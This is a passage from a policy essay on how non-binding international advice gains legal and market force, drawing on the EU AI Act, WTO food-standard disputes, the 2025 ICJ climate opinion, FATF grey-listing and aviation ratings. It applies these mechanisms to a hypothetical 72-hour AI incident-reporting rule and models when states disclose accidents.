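*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces how the definition has since changed. In 2019 an AI system was one that worked towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the OECD replaced this phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives" and added that a system "infers" from its input how to produce outputs. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act the following month, and Article 3(1) of the Act uses most of the 2023 wording but differs on autonomy. Under the 2023 text,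 systems vary in their autonomy, whereas the Act covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which is close to the 2019 phrasing.

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in all 27 EU member states without separate national laws. It covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system. A company with such software may have duties under the Act, and the most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Wording that the OECD offered as advice now helps determine who can face those fines. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so it affects developers in countries that had no vote on it.

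The Act sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. If the EU shortened this to 72 hours on the advice of a global risk body, an American developer with European customers would have to comply or face a fine. If a member state's regulator refused to apply the new limit, the Commission could take that state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties on governments. States as well as companies could then be penalised for ignoring the recommendation, but this would apply only to EU members, which have accepted that court's authority.

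### Another treaty: Codex food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food agency and WHO set up in 1963, writes standards on matters such as pesticide residues, additives and labels. For three decades governments could accept or ignore each one. In 1995 the founding agreements of the WTO came into force, among them one on food safety and animal and plant health, usually called the SPS Agreement. It made Codex standards a benchmark in trade disputes in three ways:

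- WTO members must base their food safety measures on Codex standards where these exist.
- If a measure conforms to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes that it is lawful.
- A member may protect its people more strictly than Codex recommends, but it needs a scientific justification.

The first major test began in 1996, when the United States and Canada complained to the WTO about an EU ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which farmers in both countries used. Codex had adopted standards for five of the six hormones in dispute, on the basis that residues were safe within certain limits or needed no limit.

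The WTO panel that first heard the case read the duty to "base" measures on Codex standards as a duty to conform to them. The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, overturned that reading in January 1998. It said the panel's reading would turn recommendations into binding norms, and it would not assume that sovereign states had meant to accept so heavy a duty without much clearer wording. The judges in the Wimbledon case had treated doubtful treaty language similarly.

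The EU still lost, because it had not based the ban on a proper assessment of the risks. It missed the May 1999 deadline to comply. Arbitrators then allowed the United States to retaliate against European trade worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada against a further C$11.3 million. The United States imposed 100% tariffs on products such as Roquefort cheese. The EU kept its ban, and under a 2009 deal it gave hormone-free beef better access to its market instead. The dispute is good evidence that such costs are real and that a rich government can decide to bear them.

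Peru had more success in a dispute over sardines. An EU regulation of 1989 allowed only one species, common in European waters, to carry the name "sardines" on a tin. A Codex standard also allowed related species if the label made the difference clear, for example "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported such a species, brought a case under the WTO's agreement on technical regulations, which similarly requires members to use international standards. The EU argued that only standards adopted by consensus should count. In 2002 the Appellate Body rejected this and ruled for Peru, and the EU changed its regulation the following year. Peru could never have imposed the Codex standard on Europe itself, but the standard helped it win under WTO rules. The EU probably complied because it cared much less about the name of a fish than about hormones in beef.

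The WTO model is an odd choice for reducing risk because the SPS Agreement restricts governments that regulate trade but does not require them to regulate anything. A country with no food safety law does not break it. In both disputes, the defendant was challenged for being stricter than Codex. If a trade treaty treated the 72-hour recommendation the same way, the member most likely to lose a case would be one that demanded reports within six hours.

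The presumption of lawfulness is more useful. A WTO member that turns away food because it fails a Codex standard is in a strong legal position, so careless exporters can lose sales. A treaty on trade in AI could similarly presume that members act lawfully when they refuse AI services from any developer that does not report incidents within 72 hours. The exporting state would remain free to have no reporting law, but its companies would lose customers. That would put some pressure on the state, whether or not it agreed with the recommendation.

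### Courts: the 2025 climate opinion

Courts can use advice to decide how much a vague duty requires. The clearest recent example is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly requested in a resolution that 132 states co-sponsored. In November 2024 the judges met privately with the IPCC's chair and eight other climate scientists, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Court's conclusion that the IPCC's reports are "the best available science" on the causes and consequences of climate change.

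The IPCC has no power to tell a government what to do. Its findings gained legal weight through the Court's reading of the Paris Agreement, in the opinion that the United Nations published:

1. The Paris Agreement says that parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" to achieve the objectives of their national climate plans. This is binding.
2. The duty concerns conduct, not results. A state must use due diligence, which means making its best efforts with the means it has.
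3. How much diligence the law demands depends on circumstances, including scientific knowledge, the risk of harm and urgency.
4. The IPCC found with very high confidence that risks and losses grow "with every increment of global warming". The Court therefore held that the standard is "stringent".

The Court rejected several governments' argument that they alone could decide the content of their climate plans. It held that their discretion is limited and that all the plans together must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. One government had worried that answering the General Assembly's questions would turn the Court into a lawmaker, but the judges replied that the Court "states the existing law and does not legislate". That is correct for the duty under the Paris Agreement, because states accepted it by treaty, though few of them can have known in 2015 how demanding it would become as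 the science developed.

Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, notes that the standard of diligence for preventing harm depends partly on the state of scientific information. Better science can therefore make the same duty stricter without any change to the treaty.

The penalty for a negligent state is much less certain than in the WTO. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* points out that the Court's opinion is not binding, although the opinion lists serious consequences for a breach, including a duty to stop the wrongful conduct and, in some cases, to pay reparations. To obtain a binding judgment, an injured state would need to sue a state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction and show that the breach caused its losses. National courts may also cite the opinion.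 For now, IPCC reports are semi-enforceable against states that can be sued in some court, and only influential for the others.

Suppose an AI treaty requires states to take "appropriate measures" to prevent serious harm abroad. A developer in one country keeps quiet about a failure for three weeks, during which the same failure shuts down hospitals in another country. The injured state sues, and the court has to decide what a diligent government would have done. The global risk body has found that most such failures spread within a few days, so the court might well conclude that a diligent government would have required reports within 72 hours or something equally effective. The defendant could argue that its own system worked just as well, but the body's 72-hour recommendation would make that argument harder to win.

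### Contracts that a WHO declaration activates

Contracts can give advice legal force without a legislature or court adopting it, although a court may later have to enforce them. Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, several governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that would take effect only if WHO declared a pandemic. Villarreal (2025), in *Expanding the Core Foundations of Global Health Law through a Pandemic Agreement*, calls these contracts "dormant". When WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009, the governments and companies became bound by their contracts. A government that refused to pay for its doses could have faced a claim for breach of contract, although WHO had not ordered any government to buy vaccines.

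Such clauses have so far been optional, but WHO's Pandemic Agreement would make them a permanent part of pandemic response. Vaccine makers that chose to take part would sign contracts with WHO. If a pandemic emergency were declared, those contracts would require them to make at least 10% of their output available to WHO as they produced it. No manufacturer has this duty yet, because the agreement is not in force.

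A cloud company could write the 72-hour limit for reporting AI incidents into its contracts with developers that rent its computers. A developer that hid an incident could then lose access to computing power. Governments could include a similar term when they buy AI services. This route is quick, and it can affect developers in countries with no reporting law. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a cloud company may be reluctant to cut off its best customer. Cloud contracts would also have little effect on a developer that owns its data centres.

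### A later treaty: the Sendai Framework

States sometimes turn guidance into law after they have used it for years. In 2015, UN members adopted the non-binding Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which advises governments on preventing and preparing for disasters until 2030. UN members have now agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on the protection of people in disasters, starting from draft articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. *From commitment to negotiation*, published by the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), says that the main conference will run in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027.

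Draft article 9 would require states to take "appropriate measures" to prevent and prepare for disasters, including risk assessments and early warning systems. The Sendai Framework would remain alongside the treaty as practical guidance that governments can update as hazards change. UNDRR stresses that the duty concerns conduct, not results, and depends on each state's capacities. A court or a treaty committee could therefore look to the Sendai guidance to decide which measures are appropriate, much as the International Court of Justice looked to the IPCC.

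The Commission's draft contains no court and no penalties. If the Manila conference adds none, the duty will be binding but not enforceable, and the Sendai guidance will have gained legal relevance, but states will face few consequences for ignoring it. The draft also addresses sovereignty by requiring foreign relief teams to obtain the affected state's consent, although that state could not refuse it arbitrarily.

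An AI treaty could similarly require "timely" reports and leave the 72-hour figure to separate guidance, which experts could update. Writing the figure into the treaty itself would make the duty clearer but harder to change. Either version could take too long to adopt. Twelve years will have passed between Sendai and Manila, and advice about AI from twelve years ago would be almost useless today.

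### The fight over the wording

Non-binding advice can be frank because governments lose little by letting it pass. Once it has legal effects, they have a reason to contest each line. The best-known case is the food standards on hormones, which the Codex Commission refused to adopt in 1991. In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement came into force, the United States and its allies pressed for another vote and won by 33 to 29, with seven abstentions. The Commission had about 150 members at the time, so fewer than a quarter had voted for standards that would soon feature in a WTO case against the EU.

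The narrow result made no legal difference, because the hormones panel held that it did not need to consider whether Codex had adopted a standard by consensus or by a wide or narrow majority. A bare majority in Codex could therefore change the legal position of every WTO member. Codex had another close vote in 2012, when it approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

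The contracts of 2009 led to a quarrel over the word "pandemic". The influenza turned out to be mild, and several governments had bought far more vaccine than they needed. Shortly before declaring a pandemic, WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website, and some critics accused it of serving the drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of this, but criticised WHO for causing confusion about what a pandemic was. The new definition of a pandemic emergency has no numerical threshold either, and Villarreal thinks it gives the Director-General a lot of leeway. Lobbyists will have much more reason to try to influence how the Director-General uses that leeway if a tenth of the world's pandemic vaccines depends on it.

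Salvaggio's complaint about AI is also about wording. In July 2026 the UN's new scientific panel on AI published its own definition, which mentions neither design nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that policies based on it will overlook the people who build AI systems. This fear seems exaggerated for the EU, where the AI Act specifies in separate articles which companies are responsible. But arguing about a definition early is reasonable, since the OECD's experience suggests that lawmakers may copy it.

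The 72-hour recommendation would probably face similar fights. While it was only advice, experts could choose the figure that best fitted the evidence. If market access depended on it, governments with large AI companies would want a week, or a narrower definition of a "serious" incident, and would send lawyers as well as scientists to the meetings. Requiring nine in ten governments to approve recommendations would prevent a repeat of the hormone vote, but it would also let a small group block the figure altogether. The Basel standards suggest that governments could also accept the wording and then enact it late or with changes.

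### Whether a state has consented to effects it voted against

Suppose a state votes against the 72-hour recommendation and later suffers because of it. It clearly has not agreed to the recommendation. What it may have agreed to is the arrangement that gave the recommendation its effects, and how much that consent is worth varies by route:

| Route | What the state has agreed to | How it can avoid the effects |
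|---|---|---|
| National law | Nothing, until it passes its own law | By not passing one |
| EU law | For a member, lawmaking by majority vote; for an outsider, nothing | A member would have to leave; an outsider's companies can avoid the EU market |
| Trade treaty | The use of the body's standards as a benchmark | By justifying a different rule, bearing the tariffs or leaving the treaty |
| Court | A general duty to be careful | By showing equal care, or by not accepting the court's jurisdiction |
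| Contract | Nothing, if only its companies signed | By forbidding them to sign |
| Later treaty | The treaty, if it ratifies | By not ratifying |

The hormone dispute is the hardest of these cases. When European governments signed the WTO agreements in April 1994, Codex had no standards for the hormones, having refused to adopt them three years earlier. Fifteen months after the signing, Codex adopted the standards over European opposition. The EU had accepted Codex as a source of benchmarks, including future ones, so it had consented in the legal sense. Its position resembled that of a state outvoted under a treaty that allows majority decisions.

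This is easier to defend because the WTO's system leaves members some freedom. Under the Appellate Body's ruling, the EU did not have to follow Codex, only to justify its ban with a risk assessment. It could also refuse to comply and accept retaliatory tariffs, as it did for more than a decade. A WTO member may also leave on six months' notice, though hardly any government could realistically do so. Poorer members would have found the retaliation harder to bear, so the same legal freedom is less useful to them.

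A state's consent is harder to establish when a court interprets a general duty. A state can withdraw from the Paris Agreement, as the United States did in January 2026, if it thinks the Court has read too much into it. But the Court also relied on a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the environment. Customary law arises from general practice that states accept as law, and a state cannot end its duties under it by giving notice. IPCC findings could therefore still be used against a state outside the Paris Agreement.

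A state can be affected even when it has agreed to nothing. In 2009 rich countries' contracts claimed most of the early vaccine supply, and poorer countries had to wait. They had no legal complaint, because a company may choose its customers. A state would also have no legal complaint if its developers lost customers because foreign buyers insisted on the 72-hour limit. These effects do not breach sovereignty in the legal sense, for the same reason that refusing to trade with an outsider normally does not.

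An institution that adopts the advice can protect its members' consent by fixing the version it relies on. If a trade treaty refers to the 72-hour recommendation as it stood on the date of signature, its members know what they are accepting, and a later change to 24 hours does not affect them until they agree to it. However, the treaty would go out of date as AI changes. Referring to whatever the body currently recommends avoids that problem, but it lets the body's majority help make the law, and governments that foresee this will want more control over the body.

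## Pressure through peer review, blacklists and market access

Banks and investors can make non-binding advice costly to ignore, even without being ordered to act on it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, relies heavily on this pressure. It has about 40 members, no founding treaty and no power to impose fines. Countries adopt its recommendations even though they have no legal duty to do so. In a book talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse estimated that the number of countries with strong laws against financing terrorism rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 six years later.

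### How a country gets on the list

The G7 governments set up FATF in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money, and it later began to work against the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Its standards are 40 recommendations, one of which is that countries make banks verify who their customers are and examine the riskier ones more closely. Once a country has written this into law, its own regulators can punish banks that don't comply. In 2019 Standard Chartered agreed to pay American and British authorities $1.1 billion for failures of this kind and for breaching sanctions.

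Only FATF's members set its recommendations, but nine regional bodies help apply them in more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF's *Supporting the Global Network to strengthen the fight against illicit finance* (2025). Members of the Asia/Pacific body, the APG, formally consent by committing to carry out the recommendations "according to their particular constitutional frameworks", but Morse describes the early expansion as coercive. The record supports this. FATF's first blacklist ran from 2000 to 2006 and named 23 countries and territories, none of which was a FATF member when listed.

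Countries evaluate each other. As Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe the process, it runs roughly like this:

1. A team of about five experts, drawn from other countries, visits for around ten working days. They check what the law requires and whether it works in practice.
2. The team drafts a report and negotiates over it with the country. At least 27 weeks after the visit, a plenary meeting of governments discusses the report and has the last word on its text.
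3. A country with serious failings gets time to correct them. In the current round of evaluations this is three years, according to FATF's procedures.
4. If it does too little, FATF may put it on one of two lists, which it updates every February, June and October.

Countries on FATF's grey list have agreed to an action plan and are working through it under extra monitoring. The black list, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, is for countries that FATF considers high-risk and uncooperative. FATF asks all governments to impose extra checks or countermeasures on them. The grey list had 22 names in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) mentions no additions, which would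 leave 18.

The pressure on grey-listed countries comes from regulators and banks that act on FATF's list. In June the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) acknowledged that FATF does not call for enhanced checks on these countries, but encouraged local firms to include grey-listing in their risk assessments. Many banks also have automated systems that score customers by country, and the scores change when FATF publishes a new list. A payment to a listed country may then take longer, cost more or not go through.

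### Monaco, 2022 to 2026

Monaco belongs to MONEYVAL, the regional body run by the Council of Europe, but not to FATF itself. MONEYVAL's assessors visited in early 2022. In a report published in January 2023, they found serious weaknesses in how Monaco supervised firms, prosecuted money laundering and confiscated criminal assets.

Monaco passed new laws, but FATF thought the results insufficient and grey-listed it in June 2024. Under the action plan, Monaco was to seize more suspect property, add staff to the office that analyses suspicious transactions, and impose tougher penalties on money launderers. A year later the European Commission moved to add Monaco to the EU's list of high-risk countries, which obliges EU banks to apply extra checks that the FATF listing had not required.

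By mid-October 2026 FATF had found Monaco's plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF normally sends a team to visit a country and confirm such a finding before removing it from the list. It removed Monaco on 30 October, 28 months after listing it. No outside body had ordered Monaco's parliament to do anything, and Monaco, one of the richest places in the world, could probably have afforded to stay listed for some years more.

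### What listing does to laws and to money

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls the mechanism "market enforcement" and tests it by comparing how quickly listed and unlisted countries passed strong laws against financing terrorism. Within 60 months, nearly all the listed countries had passed them, compared with about a quarter of the others. The listed countries had also started further behind, as none had such a law in 2009. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower than several listed countries.

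Countries that relied most on cross-border banking acted fastest, which fits the theory. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fear of how banks would react, because a listed country also receives a plan setting out the laws it must pass to get off the list, often with technical help.

Estimates of the financial cost of grey-listing vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), bases its main estimates on quarterly data for 2000–2017 from 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Other factors also affect capital flows, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, so Kida and Paetzold built 2,842 possible control variables and used an algorithm to select those that best predicted either capital flows or listing. With these held constant,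 capital inflows were 7.6% of GDP lower around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%.

That is a very large effect, on the scale of a financial crisis, but its size depends partly on the period measured. The headline figure covers three quarters on either side of the listing, and it falls to 4.8% with one quarter on either side. Quarters near a grey-listing made up only about 0.7% of the data, so a few unusual countries could strongly affect the estimate.

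Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, studied a larger set of listings, 45 among 86 countries. They used similar statistical controls and added a test for a sudden break in the flows at the date FATF publishes its decision. They found that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP after listing. Countries removed from the list recovered only 40–70% of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed. For an economy producing $10 billion a quarter, the loss would be $130–260 million a quarter, compared with $760 million under the older estimate.

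Other researchers doubt that listing has a general effect on lending. Morse found that cross-border bank lending to listed countries fell by about 15%, but missing data limited the calculation to ten of the 47 countries listed in the period. When critics added the missing countries, the fall shrank to about 2%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The critics suggest that banks learn little from FATF's list because they can consult dozens of other lists and buy detailed information on individual customers. In their view, governments reform because they *believe* that listing will hurt them.

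The newest study seems the most convincing, mainly because it tries to separate the effect of the published listing from the effect of what markets already knew. It finds that the damage is concentrated in emerging economies and those most open to trade and capital, which may be why averages across all countries are so unstable. Still, the critics' point matters for anyone hoping to copy FATF, because a threat that depends on governments believing it will hurt them may stop working once enough of them have been listed and noticed little harm.

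### Whether the new laws reduced crime

None of these study designs measures crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern pressure on formal finance, not success against money laundering. They also cannot observe money that moved to informal transfer systems or cryptocurrency when banks became difficult to use, as some presumably did.

For terrorism, outcomes can at least be measured by counting attacks. Morse reports fewer and less deadly attacks in countries that adopted comprehensive laws, but warns that this is only a correlation, because a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other measures too. By contrast, Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports that terrorism was still increasing three years after countries were listed. The result held in seven of eight statistical models, though the analysis is preliminary. It does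 not show that listing fails, because countries with growing terrorist movements may be more likely to be listed.

Money laundering is harder still to assess because nobody knows how much of it there is. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. They add that these estimates leave out deterrence, which could be considerable but has not been measured well. After more than three decades, there is good evidence that FATF changes laws but weak evidence that those laws achieve their purpose. A global risk body using the same method could end up with a full set of AI reporting laws without knowing whether developers were reporting their incidents.

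### Aviation safety ratings

Aviation has a comparable system, but governments rather than banks restrict access. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes safety standards and audits how well each state supervises its airlines, pilots and airports. States must follow the standards or give notice of where they differ, which is a stronger legal duty than FATF's recommendations impose. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but it publishes its audit results, and other states decide how to respond.

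In 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight, Japan and South Korea stopped approving new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand created a new aviation regulator the same year, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

The United States goes further by restricting market access. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether the national regulators of countries whose airlines fly to America, or want to, meet ICAO's standards. If a country fails, the FAA places it in Category 2. Its airlines may then keep their existing American routes but not add any, and American airlines may not sell seats on those airlines' flights as their own. The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021. For more than two years, Mexican airlines could not open new routes to their largest foreign market, while American competitors could. Mexico amended its aviation law, and the FAA restored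 its rating in September 2023.

This is easier to defend than a financial blacklist. Mexico has a seat in ICAO, which writes the standards. Under ICAO's founding treaty, no airline may run a scheduled service into another country without that country's permission, so the United States was withholding permission it had always been free to refuse. The danger is also direct, because an unsafe airliner could crash on an American city. However, Mexico had no vote on its rating, and the FAA does not rate the United States.

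### The sovereignty objection from a small state

A Pacific island country might have only a handful of banks and many families who live partly on money sent by relatives abroad. It has no vote at FATF and did not help write the 40 recommendations. Its government might think, perhaps rightly, that the country has little financial crime and that clinics need the money more than an office for analysing suspicious transactions. Morse raises a similar question about Fiji. If the government refuses to comply, foreign banks may stop handling the country's payments. Parliament still debates the law, but it has no practical choice except to pass it.

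This is arguably worse for self-government than a treaty. A government can negotiate a treaty, read its penalties in advance, and decline to sign it. Here the penalty depends on compliance departments in New York and London, which owe the island no explanation. The island also cannot appeal to a court, because no one has accused it of breaking international law.

The usual defence of this pressure, that states may choose whom they deal with, is probably correct in law. No country has a right to foreign banking services, just as Nicaragua had no general right to American trade, and states that shun an outsider are exercising their own sovereignty. In practice, though, the banks are not choosing freely either. They leave risky countries partly because their own regulators may fine them for staying, and those regulators belong to governments that wrote the standard together. Each government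 may regulate its own banks as it likes, but the combined effect on a blacklisted country is hard to distinguish from an order.

#### Vanuatu and Haiti

Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, was on the grey list from 2016 to 2018. Morse names it and Nauru as rare cases of countries that for a time had no foreign bank willing to serve them. Vanuatu's parliament passed new laws in 2017, and FATF removed the country from the list the next year. Vanuatu legally consented to everything it enacted, but consent is evidence of agreement only where a country can refuse. The reply about free choice therefore applies to the banks but hardly to Vanuatu, which imports much of its food and fuel and cannot do without foreign payments for long.

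Grey-listing has failed for a different reason in Haiti, which has been on the list since 2021, while armed gangs took over most of its capital. A government in that position can't carry out an action plan, however severe the consequences of listing, so the pressure adds to the country's troubles with little prospect of reform. Over a third of the UN's least developed countries have been grey-listed at some point, according to *A united front*, an IFC Review article giving FATF's own view.

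#### The United States

FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating in 2016 for transparency about who really owns companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those created in the United States. FATF has never grey-listed the country. If it did, banks could hardly avoid the dollar, because much of world trade is conducted in it.

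Russia is a less extreme case. FATF suspended its membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, yet it is on neither list. Critics see a pattern in which jurisdictions avoid listing. Afronomicslaw, a forum on international economic law with an African focus, points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan have never been listed, although all four are leading suppliers of financial secrecy.

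FATF has tried to correct the imbalance. Its criteria give priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries and those with financial assets above $10 billion, and normally leave out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk (FATF, 2024). More than half of the countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa in early 2025 (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025), compared with four of the 18 by November 2026. FATF has also listed its own members, including Turkey and South Africa. But even if the list were perfectly fair, banks would still lack the means to punish the largest economies.

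Market pressure therefore leaves a state's legal consent intact, but its practical freedom to refuse depends on its size and wealth. Monaco could have refused and accepted the economic harm, and the United States largely did refuse. For Vanuatu, passing the law was closer to a condition of staying in the world economy. Giving such countries a vote on the standard, or paying for them to meet it, would make the demand much easier to justify, even though they still could not realistically refuse.

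### Which catastrophic-risk standards could work this way

The method works only for conduct that outsiders can observe. FATF's assessors can read a law and count prosecutions, and the FAA can check whether a regulator employs trained inspectors. The method also needs a chokepoint, meaning something a country needs and a few others control, such as dollar payments or permission to land. Whoever controls the chokepoint has to care about the rating. Banks care because they fear fines, and they would probably care much less about a list that no regulator mentioned.

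Few standards for catastrophic risks would meet all these conditions:

| Standard | Can outsiders see compliance? | Chokepoint | Who would act on a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences | Yes, by placing test orders | Suppliers and makers of the machines | Research funders and large customers |
| States require AI incident reports within 72 hours | The law is visible; a hidden incident is not | Advanced chips and cloud computing | Chip-exporting states; cloud companies if regulators held them responsible |
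| Laboratories handle pandemic viruses safely | Only with inspections | Weak; much of the equipment is ordinary | Funders and scientific partners, but not military sponsors |
| States keep no secret germ weapons | Hardly at all | None | Governments, through sanctions |

This kind of pressure is best suited to enforcing the screening of DNA orders. In 2023 researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the order. A global risk body could repeat such tests every year and publish the results by country. Universities and research funders could then refuse to buy from suppliers in countries that did badly. Pressure on suppliers will become less effective as laboratories acquire desktop machines that make DNA, unless the machines themselves screen what they make.

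This kind of pressure only partly suits the 72-hour rule for reporting AI incidents. The body could easily rate whether a country has a reporting law, a regulator with enough staff and real penalties for failing to report. But it could not see incidents that developers concealed, so a country might earn a good rating with a law that nobody obeyed. Whistleblowers and reports from affected customers abroad would help a little.

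Advanced chips are a chokepoint too, since most countries import them. A middle-sized country that wanted to host large data centres might well pass a reporting law to keep its supply. But American companies design most of those chips, and the United States would be rating itself or ignoring the rating, as it can with FATF. A bad rating would give China another reason to build its own supply.

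## Whether the body that informs should also judge and punish

A global risk body will hear about most concealed AI incidents only if a government, developer or employee tells it, and they may keep quiet if the body can punish them for what they reveal. Some people therefore think it should be purely an information body, which collects, assesses and publishes evidence but cannot rule on compliance or punish.

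The argument is about whether one body should find facts, judge and enforce. If a government reported a serious AI incident after three weeks instead of within 72 hours, an information body would record what failed and when the report arrived. Others would decide whether the government had broken the rules and whether to penalize it.

### Four arguments for separation

States know more about their own accidents than any outsider does, and they have good reason to say little to an institution that can penalise them. This argument from candour is the most practical of the four, because a risk body that hears of no accidents has little to assess. But a government may fear other countries' reactions as much as the body's penalties, and removing the body's power to punish does little for candour if publishing the report leads others to punish. South Africa reported the Omicron variant under rules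 that contain no penalties, and other countries still shut out its travellers.

A body that both informs and punishes may also lose credibility. An institution that wants to win a case has a motive to select its evidence, and readers who suspect this will discount even its honest findings. In the 1960s and early 1970s, American pilots took part in a study of near collisions run by their regulator, the FAA. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that they came to believe the FAA had manipulated the data or left some out. However, giving up the power to punish is not enough to earn trust. The IPCC cannot penalise anyone, and its opponents still accuse it of fitting the science to a policy. Many courts find the facts and deliver the verdict in a single judgment, and people mostly accept this because hearings are public, judges give reasons and the loser can appeal.

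The argument from fairness is that nobody should judge a case they built. An inspector who has spent a year collecting evidence against a government has probably grown attached to the accusation, and a fresh judge is more likely to notice an innocent explanation. This argument is persuasive, but it does not require two institutions. One institution could assign different people to investigate and to rule, as long as the investigators could not pressure the judges.

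Competence is another reason to separate these roles. Governments choose scientists for their knowledge of viruses or software, which does little to prepare them to decide whether a treaty exception applies or whether a penalty would drive a member out. Charles Billings, a physician who helped to found NASA's aviation reporting system, thought that people who run aviation should decide how to use the system's findings, because every change raises questions of cost and feasibility. In a passage quoted in NASA's *ASRS*, he wrote that the system "must remain objective and dispassionate if it is to be credible". But a separate panel of lawyers might misread the technical evidence, and technical questions are hard to separate from legal and political ones. Whether an AI incident was "serious" depends partly on engineering and partly on how much harm people will accept, so the scientists who classify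 incidents already decide part of the case.

### When a state will report an accident

A small model illustrates the argument from candour. A state has had a laboratory accident that no outsider has noticed. If it reports the accident, it receives help worth 4. If others punish it, it loses 10. If it hides the accident, others find out with probability *q* and punish it.

When reporting brings punishment, the state gets 4 − 10 = −6 by reporting and can expect −10*q* by hiding. It reports only if

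*−6 > −10q*, which means *q > 1 − 4/10 = 0.6*.

A state that puts the chance of discovery at 20% will therefore keep quiet. It loses the help, and its neighbours lose the warning.

If nobody can use the report to punish, the state always reports. Other evidence may still come to light and lead to punishment, but that could happen whether or not the state reports, so reporting adds 4 at no extra risk. The table compares several arrangements for a state with a 20% chance of discovery:

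| Arrangement | Expected result of reporting | Expected result of hiding | The state reports if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty of 10, whether or not the state reports | −6 | −2 | *q* is above 0.6 |
| Penalty of 5 for a state that reports | −1 | −2 | *q* is above 0.1 |
| Penalty of 20 for a state that hides, 10 for one that reports | −6 | −4 | *q* is above 0.3 |
| Nobody may use the report as evidence | 2 | −2 | Always |
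| Full immunity for a state that reports | 4 | −2 | Always |

Leniency can achieve much of what immunity would. Halving the penalty for states that report would persuade this state to do so, and a penalty below 4 would persuade it even if it had no fear of discovery. Better detection also helps. Whistleblowers, foreign customers or inspectors like those who visit nuclear and chemical sites might raise *q* from 0.2 to 0.7, and the state would then report even at the full penalty. Raising the penalty for reporters and concealers alike makes reporting less attractive. At a penalty of 20, the state would report only if *q* were above 0.8, because the help would offset a smaller share of the loss.

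Immunity weakens deterrence, since a government that expects no penalty has less reason to prevent accidents. The loss is smaller than the full penalty of 10 suggests, because a penalty that reaches one concealed accident in five deters only as much as a certain penalty of 2. The half penalty for states that report keeps some deterrence, because such a state still ends up 1 worse off after the help it receives.

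A reporting state's protection comes from the rule on who may see or use its report, so dividing the work between two institutions does not change these results by itself. If an information body receives the report and passes it to a separate tribunal that does the punishing, the state still gets −6 by reporting and the threshold is still 0.6, as if one institution did both jobs.

States also have to believe in that rule. Let *r* be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that its report will leak to the tribunal when no other evidence would have reached it. The state reports if

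*10 × (1 − q) × r < 4*.

With *q* at 0.2, the state will accept up to a 50% risk of leaks. When *r* is 1, the formula gives the original threshold of 0.6. But if the help were worth only 0.5, the state would keep quiet once it put the risk above about 6%. People who gain little by reporting therefore need a promise they trust almost completely.

### The FAA's scheme and NASA's

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. According to Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting system, United had also told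 the FAA, which did not know what to do with the information. Her account appears in *Secret is safe*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

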